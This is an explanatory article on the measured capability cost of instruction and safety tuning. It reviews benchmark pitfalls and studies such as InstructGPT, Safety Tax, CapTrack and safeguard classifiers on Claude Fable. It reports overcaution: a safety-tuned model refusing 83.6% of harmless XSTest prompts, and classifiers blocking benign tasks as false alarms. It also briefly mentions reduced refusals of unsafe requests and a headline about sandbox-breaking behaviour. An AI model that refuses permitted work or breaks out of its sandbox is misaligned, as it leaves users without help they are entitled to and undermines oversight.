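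Adding worked examples to the base model's prompt can change whether tuning appears to help or hurt. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) gave base models up to 20 attempts at each question. With worked examples, a small Llama model's score rose from 56.7% to 73.9% on GSM8K but fell from 62.1% to 46.4% on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. If a tuned version scored 65% on GSM8K, tuning would appear to raise the score by about 8 points compared with the base model without examples, but lower it by about 9 compared with the base model with them.

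No prompt is perfectly neutral. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) gave worked examples only to base models, to teach them the answer format. This is reasonable, but the MedCalc result shows that examples can also hurt performance, so it is safer to report scores with and without them.

Standard testing software doesn't remove the problem. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025) describes a widely used program whose chat version of MMLU-Pro doesn't give Qwen 3 models the separate space in which they learned to reason. A tuned model could lose points just because the software is out of date.

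### A loss that became a gain

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, an August 2026 study of models trained to reason in Greek, shows how much the wording of a prompt can affect results. Scores on common-sense questions fell by 3.0 points after fine-tuning, and all 12 fine-tuned versions scored lower. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions with a prompt that allowed only a letter as the answer, the loss became a 1.7-point gain.

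On 300 questions, these differences amount to about nine questions lost and five gained. The 12 results in the same direction may be less convincing than they look, because all 12 versions were compared with the same original model, and an unusually good score for that model would make every version look worse.

The letter-only result suggests that the models still had the knowledge, but it isn't automatically the right one to use, because the loss still affects someone who wants a reasoned answer. The letter-only prompt also lowered the original model's score on logic questions to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing, so it would have been a poor choice for that test.

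### How marking creates a tax

The Greek study's first marking program took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. If a model chose B and then explained why C and D were wrong, the program recorded D. This penalised wordy models and gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 points on one test. Reading the answer from the line where the prompt asked for it removed the error.

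Models can also omit the requested line. On mathematics, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3% and the original 92.9%, a loss of 9.6 points. Among replies that included the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%, so most of the apparent loss occurred in replies that did not follow the format. This comparison slightly favors the fine-tuned model, because models may be more likely to include the line when a question is easy.

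Long answers cause a similar problem if the software stops a reply after a fixed number of tokens. A tuned model that explains more may reach the limit before giving its answer. Greek needs 2.3–2.5 times as many tokens per word as English in the models studied, so the same limit is much stricter for a model that reasons in Greek. A higher limit, together with a count of unfinished replies, is better. Comparing only replies of similar length doesn't fix the problem, since models tend to write more on questions that are hard for them.

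Safety tuning adds refusals, which many tests mark as wrong answers. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to sensitive survey questions with the views of people in the Middle East and North Africa. Over three stages of post-training, one OLMo model's refusal rate rose from 9.3% to 35.7%. Its remaining answers moved closer to the survey results, from 0.60 to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. If refusals counted as zero, its overall score would fall from 0.54 to 0.43.

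Which figure is appropriate depends on the question. Refusing to answer a harmless survey question is a real cost to the user, although it doesn't mean the model knows less. Refusing to explain how to make a weapon is what safety tuning is for, and counting it as lost ability would turn a success into a tax. Reporting the refusal rate separately from accuracy on answered questions avoids mixing them up. (Zahraei and colleagues use "safety tax" for something else again, the difference in refusal rates between sensitive and harmless questions.)

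Multiple-choice tests can hide refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used questions from WMDP, a test of potentially dangerous knowledge. Models often refused the open-ended versions but almost never refused when they had to give a letter. Their multiple-choice answers were correct about as often on questions they usually refused in open-ended form as on questions they never refused. Someone comparing the two formats could therefore mistake a difference in refusals for a difference in knowledge.

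### Counting what was lost and gained

A net score hides how many individual answers changed. Comparing the two models question by question gives four groups:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | kept | lost |
| **Wrong before** | gained | still wrong |

Suppose a model answers 10 fewer of 1,000 questions correctly after alignment training. It might have lost 30 correct answers and gained 20, or lost 15 and gained 5. The tax is one percentage point in both cases, but the second is stronger evidence of a real decline because a larger share of the changed answers got worse.

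Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of McNemar's test, a statistical method from 1947. It ignores the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. If training made no overall difference, each remaining question is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the difference in standard errors is approximately

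*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

| Lost | Gained | *z* | Chance of at least this many losses if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 15 | 5 | 2.2 | 2% |

Only the result with 15 losses is significant at the usual 5% level. It would not be significant in a test that treated the two scores as coming from different sets of questions, because for scores of about 70%, the standard error of the difference would be 2 points, twice the size of the drop.

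The paired test measures net decline, so it can miss cases where a model loses one ability while gaining another. Harmon and colleagues argue that these cases matter, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore report losses and gains separately.

Some of those losses will be noise. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice with the same settings, and 1.3% of its results changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%. On 1,000 questions, that is 13 to 28 changes without any training. Running the model twice before training shows how many changes to expect from noise.

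Lucky guesses add more. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions a model gets right by luck before training and wrong afterwards as

((1 − *A*_before) / (*k* − 1)) × (1 − *A*_after)

where *A* is accuracy and *k* is the number of options. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, this gives (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 0.02. A raw loss of 10% of the questions therefore becomes 8% (the paper's own example says about 6%, which doesn't match its formula). The correction assumes that the guesses before and after training are independent. A model that always picks A when unsure will repeat many of its guesses, so the formula will subtract too much.

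The number of questions needed to detect a loss depends on how many results change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss at the 5% level, a researcher needs about 3,100 questions if 5% of the results change and about 12,400 if 20% do. Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions to detect a 0.3-point drop in a compressed 70-billion-parameter model. Only about 4% of that model's results had changed, and alignment training may change many more.

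Even a clear result applies only to the two models tested. In the Greek study, three training runs of one model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, although they differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. Using more test questions can't remove that variation, so researchers need to repeat the training to show that a method causes a loss, rather than that one run went badly. Detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs of each method, according to the Greek study, although three runs are too few to measure the variation precisely.

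### Why a test can miss a real tax

A test that is too easy can hide a large loss. In its simplest form, the S-shaped curve from item response theory, σ(θ − *b*), gives the chance of a correct answer from the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty *b*. If alignment training lowers θ by 0.5, the measured tax depends on the test:

| Test | θ − *b* before | Score before | Score after | Tax |
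|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 4 | 98.2% | 97.1% | 1.1 points |
| Well matched | 0 | 50.0% | 37.8% | 12.2 points |
| Very hard | −4 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 0.7 points |

The loss of ability is identical in each row. On a nearly saturated benchmark, the resulting drop in score could be mistaken for noise, and on a very hard one, the score can barely fall. Guessing can make a hard test look only moderately hard. A model that scores 30% on four-option questions knows only about 7% of the answers after correction for chance, so it can lose at most about 7 points of real knowledge.

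Shortening tests to save money could also hide damage from alignment training. Kübler and colleagues found that 5,604 of the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions gave the same result in ten runs of one model, and they recommend removing such questions when checking for damage. In one of their comparisons, this would have discarded 202 of 1,864 changed results. That is an acceptable loss when testing compression, which adds small errors throughout a model. Alignment training might instead make a model fail questions it had always answered correctly, and the shortened test would omit those questions.

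Training on material that resembles the test can also hide a loss. If multiple-choice practice raises a model's MMLU score by 5 points and safety tuning lowers it by 3, the score still rises by 2. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* marks any test whose subject appears in the fine-tuning data and leaves it out of comparisons between subjects.

The overlap can be hard to notice. The Greek study used the same family of commercial models to write training examples and to translate mathematics questions for its test. With the machine-translated questions included, a fine-tuned model appeared to beat the original by 0.6 points, but on 250 questions translated by people, the original led by 1.1 points. That lead is only about three questions, but the original model also scored 4.9 points lower on the machine translations than on the human ones. The fine-tuned models scored slightly higher on the machine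 translations, probably because fine-tuning had adapted them to the translation model's style of Greek.

### Young's geometric definition

Young proposes estimating the tax before any alignment training, from the model's internal activity. At a given layer, this activity is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction, *v*, makes the model safer, and that moving it in other directions improves abilities such as mathematics or coding. These ability directions span a "capability subspace", *C*.

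The tax rate is the squared length of the part of *v* that lies in this subspace:

τ = ‖*P*_C *v*‖²

Here *v* has length 1, and *P*_C projects it onto *C*, as a light directly overhead casts a stick's shadow on the ground. With a single ability, τ = cos²α, where α is the angle between the safety and ability directions. An angle of 60° gives τ = 0.5² = 0.25, and a right angle gives τ = 0.

If training can move the activity by at most a distance *B*, the largest safety gain that leaves the ability unchanged is *B*√(1 − τ). At 60°, the rate τ is 0.25 and this gain is 0.87*B*, so the model can get 87% of the maximum safety gain without losing any of the ability. A rate of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that the model loses 25% of its ability.

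The word "tax" is also misleading, because the rate is a squared cosine and squaring removes the sign. Angles of 60° and 120° between the safety and ability directions both give a rate of 0.25, but moving one unit towards safety improves the ability by 0.5 units at 60° and reduces it by 0.5 at 120°. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a loss of ability. By the paper's equations, this is true for a single ability only if the two directions are opposite. If they are the same, safety and ability rise together. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and ability are linked, but predicting a loss also requires the sign.

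Young expects part of the overlap to shrink in larger models. Two unrelated directions in a space of *d* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*d*, so 100 unrelated abilities in a 4,096-dimensional model would contribute about 100/4,096, or 0.024. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain, such as the overlap between persuasive and manipulative writing, which both depend on understanding the reader.

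The theory relies on several simplifications. It treats safety and abilities as straight directions, and covers only changes small enough that those directions don't change. It uses the average change over many prompts, which could hide a severe loss on a few. It also takes the safety direction as given, so a low tax rate isn't useful if that direction doesn't capture what people mean by safety.

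Young ran no experiments. Young shows that the theory fits several earlier results, but acknowledges that any theory with an adjustable degree of overlap would fit them too.

Some independent evidence supports the assumption that safety is roughly a single direction. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared the internal activity of base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. Here too, the chat template distorted the measurement, because the change appeared to involve 2.0–3.9 times as many dimensions when only the tuned model received the template as when both did. When both received it, 12–17 dimensions out of more than 3,500 accounted for 95% of the change on harmful requests.

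Nakamura then removed the three largest components of the change, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions had little effect. A few directions therefore control refusal in Gemma, but refusal in the other two models needs a more complicated description, and refusal is only one part of safety.

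Nakamura didn't measure ability directions, so these results don't test Young's main prediction. Testing it would require measuring the angles for several abilities before safety tuning, then checking whether they predict which scores fall and by how much.

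## How large is the cost of instruction and safety tuning?

Published experiments report losses ranging from none to about half of a model's score. GPT-4 did as well on exams after tuning as before, while one reasoning model's average score fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after training on 1,000 refusals. Much of this range comes from differences in training data and in what the researchers compared. For the leading models of 2026, the clearest figures measure a separate loss, which occurs when safeguards block a request and doesn't involve the model's weights.

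### InstructGPT's losses on language tests

OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations from hired contractors, then applying RLHF with the contractors' rankings of replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports that contractors preferred the largest version's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The two training stages took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

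But reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public language tests, and the paper calls this loss an alignment tax. These are the results for the largest model, with worked examples in the prompt and scores out of 100:

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that need some reasoning) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
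| French–English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The last column shows the researchers' remedy, which was to keep some pre-training going during reinforcement learning. Training then tried to raise the total of three terms:

reward − β × KL + γ × (log-probability of pre-training text)

The first term is the reward model's score. The second penalises replies that differ from those the model gave when reinforcement learning began. The third, with its coefficient γ set to 27.8, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well.

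A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the old one on the new prompts, didn't work as a substitute. In the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value. The reward dropped significantly, but the performance losses on SQuAD and DROP remained.

The loss that remained after the remedy depended on the prompt. The final model was 12.3 points behind GPT-3 on DROP without worked examples but only 1.9 points behind with them, so it could still do most of the task once it saw what the answers should look like. Scoring may account for part of the 12.3-point gap, because DROP grades a reply by how many words it shares with a short reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44", the reply "People aged 25 to 44" is right but gets only 0.75, since two of its five words don't match.

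These losses come from instruction tuning. During training, OpenAI told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness, and teaching the model to refuse requests was still an idea for later research.

### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

Anthropic trained for harmlessness as well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers held two kinds of conversation with a model. In one, they asked for help and picked the better of two replies. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, and training then made such replies less likely.

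The researchers averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, Lambada and TriviaQA. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the training lowered the scores of small models, which the paper describes as a severe loss. It raised the scores of the two largest models, which had 13 and 52 billion parameters, though mainly not on TriviaQA. The same training improved programming in models that had first trained on code. Askell and colleagues had already seen a similar difference between small and large models from a prompt alone.

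When the prompt did contain worked examples, the large models scored about the same before and after tuning. Examples show a base model what kind of answer to give. If tuning helps only when there are no examples, it has probably made the model's existing knowledge easier to access and added little to it.

Bai and colleagues answer whether alignment training compromises ability with "an almost-categorical no" for large models. Their comparison of the finished assistants with base models supports this for helpfulness and harmlessness training combined. But harmlessness training could still have reduced ability if helpfulness training improved it by more. They also trained helpful-only models, which people could provoke into harmful replies far more easily. Those models would be a better baseline for measuring how harmlessness training affects ability.

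### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the version after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The average hardly moved, although single exams did:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Law school admission (LSAT) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT, mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| SAT, writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |
| GRE, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
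| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Differences of this size on single exams could easily be noise because each exam has so few questions. The two GRE scores correspond to 23 and 27 right answers out of 40, and the chemistry scores to 31 and 38 out of 60. These results therefore don't establish that RLHF teaches chemistry or erases art history, and the average is much better evidence than any single row.

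OpenAI left out the questions that require a written answer because a model that follows instructions has an advantage on them. That was reasonable if the aim was to compare knowledge, but it means the comparison can't show the main benefit of tuning or any damage to writing. Like Anthropic's comparison, it starts from the base model, so it can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of safety tuning.

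### Safety tuning in reasoning models

Reasoning models gave researchers a new "before" to measure from. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took three open models of 32 billion parameters that other teams had already trained to reason, and fine-tuned them on nothing but safety examples. They used two datasets, each with 1,000 harmful requests, and went through them five times:

- DirectRefusal pairs each request with the same kind of short, fixed thinking and an immediate refusal.
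- SafeChain gives long working, written by a DeepSeek reasoning model, before the reply.

To measure safety, they put 1,000 new harmful prompts to each model and had a moderation model count the harmful answers. For the model s1.1-32B, the results in percent were:

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.70 |
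| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the model then scored lower on all three tests than it had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average test score by 7.1 points. AIME counts for a third of that average despite having only 30 problems, and the drop is 5.2 points if every question is weighted equally. The SafeChain paper had reported that it could improve some reasoning scores, but Huang and colleagues did not find this here.

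They tested the other two models on GPQA only:

| | GPQA before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | Harmful before | DirectRefusal | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.70 | 6.30 | 42.10 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.50 | 1.20 | 30.50 |

LIMO with SafeChain had the worst trade-off between accuracy and safety in the study, because the model lost eight points of accuracy and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

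Huang and colleagues see a trade-off between safety and reasoning that seems unavoidable when safety training comes after reasoning training. The losses are large and consistent enough to rule out noise as the main cause, but they don't show that the safety content is responsible. A model trained five times over on 1,000 examples of very short thinking may learn to think briefly about everything. In that case, the loss would come from format specialisation, even though the model also learned to refuse. A control model trained on 1,000 equally short answers to harmless questions would help to settle this. SafeChain, whose examples contain long working, led to a much smaller loss, which suggests that brevity caused much of the damage.

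Later results with the same datasets show smaller losses. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which proposes a different way of making safety data, reports that training on DirectRefusal lowered the average reasoning score of Qwen3-0.6B from 44.95% to 40.62%, and training on SafeChain lowered it to 39.86%. In an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, SafeChain and two other datasets lowered the average by between 3.2 and 4.8 points. But the main damage from DirectRefusal in the small Qwen model was excessive refusal. The model refused 83.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for this problem.

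### Does reasoning collapse suddenly?

Pollanen (2026) argues in *The Viscosity of Logic* that performance can drop suddenly rather than gradually as a model gets more safety or preference training. That would make it harder for a developer to stop before the loss became too large.

The experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. For a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l*, training lowers

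loss = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(*w*)/π₀(*w*)) − ln(π(*l*)/π₀(*l*)) ] )

where π is the probability the model now gives a reply, π₀ is the probability it gave at the start, and σ is the S-shaped function from item response theory. The loss falls as the model comes to favour *w* over *l* more than it used to. Pollanen trained fresh copies of three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β, then measured how much more probable each copy found the right answer than a wrong one on a few fixed questions. A positive margin means that the model preferred the right answer.

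For Mistral-7B, the average margin on logic was:

| β | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic margin | −0.40 | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.38 |

The margin is positive only in a narrow band and negative on both sides of it, so this isn't a simple collapse. The other two models had no such band. Llama 2's logic margin stayed negative, and Qwen 1.5 changed gradually.

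The band may be mostly chance. There were only three logic questions, and when Pollanen repeated the training five times at β = 0.006, the results had a standard deviation of about 0.13, not far below the highest margin in the table (0.16). Mistral's score on GSM8K, a far bigger test, was highest at β = 0.020, just outside the band. The paper describes the logic margin at β = 0.020 as strongly negative, but its table gives −0.02. The sweep also has no result for the model before DPO, so it shows how the logic margin varied with β but not how much DPO lowered it.

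It is also unclear whether a higher β means more pressure or less. Pollanen treats it as more. But in the original derivation of DPO, β weights a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a higher value should keep the model closer to that starting point. Pollanen speculates along those lines later in the paper.

A further experiment tested whether the damage persists. Mistral models trained at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01 ended with an average logic margin of −0.12, against +0.29 for models trained only at 0.01. Pollanen attributes the difference to the time spent at the higher value, but those models also had twice as much training, which can cause forgetting on its own. The study is a good reason to repeat runs and test several settings before trusting a measured alignment tax, but it is weak evidence that reasoning collapses abruptly.

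### When safeguards block requests

A model can also become less useful without any change to its weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same trained model. Fable, the public version, has extra classifiers that screen for dangerous requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. When they block a request, a weaker Claude model usually answers instead.

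Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives both versions' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The previous pair, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 45% and 42%.

The 5.1-point gap is only about two standard errors, so it would be somewhat weak evidence on its own. But the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". As paddo points out, the benchmark isn't about cybersecurity, so the interventions were probably false alarms. The word "earlier" suggests that the gap would be smaller with newer safeguards.

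The cost of blocking is easy to write down:

cost = *b* × (*M* − *F*)

*b* is the share of tasks blocked, *M* is the unrestricted model's average score on those tasks, and *F* is the average score of whatever answers in its place. If the safeguards block 10% of tasks, and the two models would score 60% and 40% on them, the overall score drops by 2 points. If the tester gives every blocked task a zero, it drops by 6 points. According to paddo, Anthropic scored blocked tasks as zero on two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench. That will overstate what users lose if the weaker model would have solved some of the tasks.

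For most people *b* is small. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard on average. But *b* can be very large for particular kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate the model. Its fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was reported as 100%, so a score from that test would measure the fallback model instead of Fable 5.

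Fable 5.2 has since reduced the number of blocks by about 55% from Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Fable still blocks most biology research, so a biologist without access to Mythos gets answers from the older Claude Opus 5 and sees nearly the full loss in performance. A novelist may never notice a difference. The 5.1 pair is still the better measure of this loss, because the 5.2 benchmark results listed by Hindustan Times don't give scores for both Fable and Mythos on any test.

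None of these gaps shows what safety tuning did to the weights, because Mythos was safety-tuned too. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version of the model without safeguards. Comparing that version's general abilities with those of Mythos would come much closer to showing this, but the capability scores in the system card are for the finished models.

### The argument that the tax is negative

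*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that RLHF adds to a model's abilities. The strongest support for this view is that people can get little use out of a base model. Tuning makes the model's knowledge available on request, and users can't benefit from an ability they can't access. Bai and colleagues concluded that there was little reason to deploy a model without such training.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis. Human markers gave the base version of DeepSeek V3 2.7% of the available marks and the base version of Ministral 3 14B 2.5%, while the tuned versions of both did far better. DeepSeek V3 almost certainly learned much more about language from its training text than its base score suggests, so the base version must have failed mainly at turning what it knew into answers. The size of the gain from tuning is uncertain because the base and tuned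 models also had different prompts and output limits.

The reply is that all of this is a benefit of instruction tuning. A company that cared nothing for safety would still teach its model to follow instructions, because customers want that. What it would save by skipping safety tuning is the difference between a helpful model and a helpful model that also refuses dangerous requests. The comparisons so far cover different parts of the process:

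| Comparison | What the difference includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT, without the pre-training mix | Instruction tuning | Losses on several language tests |
| Anthropic's base models and 2022 assistants | Instruction and safety tuning | Loss in small models, gain in large ones |
| GPT-4 before and after RLHF | Instruction and safety tuning | +0.3 points |
| s1.1-32B before and after safety data | Safety tuning and the side effects of extra training | −7.1 or −30.9 points |
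| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Blocked requests | −5.1 points |

Those who say the tax is negative can answer that alignment includes following a person's intentions, as Ouyang and colleagues define it. Under that definition, there is good evidence that the tax on a large model is often negative. But this doesn't mean that safety tuning alone comes without a tax. In the one comparison in the table that adds only safety data to a model already able to follow instructions, the score fell.

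### Why the results differ

Bai and colleagues favour model size as the explanation and warn against drawing conclusions from small models alone, but this explanation doesn't hold across studies. In the InstructGPT experiments, reinforcement learning without the pre-training mix lowered the largest model's SQuAD score by 17.8 points and the smallest model's by 10.8, with a similar pattern in translation. With DirectRefusal, a model with 0.6 billion parameters lost about four points and one with 32 billion lost about 31.

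Changing only the training data made a large difference. For every 10-point fall in harmful answers, s1.1-32B lost 3.9 points on GPQA when trained on DirectRefusal and 2.4 when trained on SafeChain. The DeepSeek model lost 3.4 and 1.2. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's performance only a little because a related model had written it, which fits the evidence that models forget less when they train on text like their own. SafeChain also made that model only slightly safer.

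The order of training matters because each stage can undo part of the one before. Huang and colleagues did safety training last and included no reasoning problems, so nothing in the data helped preserve the model's long reasoning. They acknowledge that their pipeline is simplified. DeepSeek reports that R1's final training stage targeted helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together. InstructGPT's recovery on SQuAD also suggests that mixing in earlier training data preserves much of the performance that would otherwise be lost.

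The choice of test can make the same loss look smaller or larger. Worked examples cut InstructGPT's remaining deficit on DROP from 12.3 points to 1.9. Multiple-choice tests also make losses look smaller, because models can score points by guessing. On GPQA, which has four options per question, s1.1-32B fell from 58.6% to 35.4% after DirectRefusal training, a loss of 23 points. Corrected for guessing, its score fell from 45% to 14%, a loss of 31 points.

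## Which losses do accuracy tests miss?

After tuning, a model can score as well as before on standard tests and still be worse to use. It may lose some of its skill in other languages, give the same wrong answer every time, or refuse harmless requests. Most benchmarks measure only the share of questions a model gets right, so these changes may not affect the score.

### A wider set of tests

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, combined 28 existing benchmarks to look for such changes, adapting some of them. They sort what they measure into three groups:

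- **CAN** covers what a model can do with an ideal prompt, such as recalling facts, reasoning, and coping with reworded questions or other languages.
- **WILL** covers what it does by default, including whether it answers, how much of the subject it covers and how long its replies are.
- **HOW** covers how well it carries out a request, for example by using the right output format, keeping track of a conversation or citing its sources.

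One way to measure forgetting is to test a model before and after tuning and report the change as a percentage of its original score. On this scale, a fall of more than 20% counts as catastrophic, and a fall of less than 1% counts as no forgetting. Relative changes can exaggerate losses on tests where the model was already weak. A fall from 10 points to 7 is a 30% loss and counts as catastrophic, while a fall from 90 to 80 is an 11% loss and counts only as "major".

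The researchers applied these tests to seven open models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, which they trained further on mixtures of general and legal or medical data. All seven could already follow instructions, so the results cover only the part of the alignment tax that comes from further tuning.

After legal training, the multilingual score of the largest model, Qwen3-Next, fell by 16.4%. That score comes from tests such as school mathematics problems in several languages. The model's scores rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, so a developer who checked only those two benchmarks would have missed the loss.

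Other models changed more. These are the average changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal mixture:

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Coverage of the subject | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of formatting, such as bullet points | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

Llama's multilingual score fell by up to 29.4%, while Gemma's barely changed. Larger models did not consistently have smaller losses. The legal subject matter doesn't seem to be the main cause, because replacing the legal training data with general instruction data reduced some losses and increased others.

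The training method mattered more. In a comparison with matched data and settings, supervised fine-tuning lowered scores by an average of 12.7% and DPO by 2.7%. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning also reduced Llama's loss in following instructions from 13.5% to 1.7%. But DPO used alone reduced Llama's refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1% and lowered some multilingual scores by about 9%.

Some of these changes may not be losses. Many people would welcome shorter replies with fewer bullet points. One of the largest falls, 54.9% for Gemma, was in how often the model complied with requests that left out necessary details, and declining such a request is sometimes right. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are trade-offs that depend on how the model is used. The multilingual and conversation results are stronger evidence of harm, because hardly anyone wants a model to get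 worse in those areas.

### How preference training narrows the range of answers

As in InstructGPT's training, RLHF usually balances the reward against a KL penalty with coefficient β. The model that strikes this balance perfectly gives each reply *y* with probability

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and *r* is the reward. DPO aims for the same result.

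The exponential turns a mild preference into near-certainty. Suppose a model gives reply A 60% of the time and reply B 40%, and people slightly prefer A, so its reward is higher by 0.3. If β is 0.1, the odds of A over B rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e³ ≈ 30, and the model gives A about 97% of the time. The chance of getting A ten times in a row rises from 0.6% to 72%. Whether A is true affects this shift only through its effect on what people prefer.

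Tuning can narrow the range of answers a model gives. Liu (2026) measured this in *The Alignment Tax* with TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu drew ten answers to each question from a tuned model and grouped them by meaning. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group.

That figure comes from a strict method that compares pairs of neighbouring words, so it can treat two wordings of the same answer as different. A second method, which compares numerical representations of meaning, gave a share of 79%, but it may wrongly group answers that differ in one crucial word. Choosing tokens more randomly helped very little. Even at a high setting, 38% of questions produced a single group.

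The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Using the strict method, Liu found these shares:

| Model | Questions with only one meaning in ten answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, tuned | 5.5% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 1.0% |
| Tulu 3, after DPO and further reinforcement learning | 0.5% |

Liu attributes the narrowing to DPO. Zephyr's share rose from 0.0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. This fits the formula, but the increase is small, and Qwen's much larger increase came from a different model family. Tulu 3 also went through DPO but kept almost all of its variety. Preference training can therefore narrow a model's answers, but the amount depends on the rest of the training.

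Ten identical answers are ideal if someone wants the capital of France. They are a loss for someone who wants ten ideas for a story, and for software that uses disagreement between answers to detect mistakes. Such software asks the same question several times and computes the entropy of the answers,

*H* = −Σ *p*_c ln *p*_c

where *p*_c is the share of answers with meaning *c*. If seven answers out of ten say one thing and three say another, *H* is 0.61, a sign that the model is unsure. If all ten agree, *H* is zero, even if all ten are wrong.

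On questions with a single group, *H* is always zero, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC on these questions is exactly 0.5, the same as chance. This follows from the arithmetic, so the finding is the number of questions affected.

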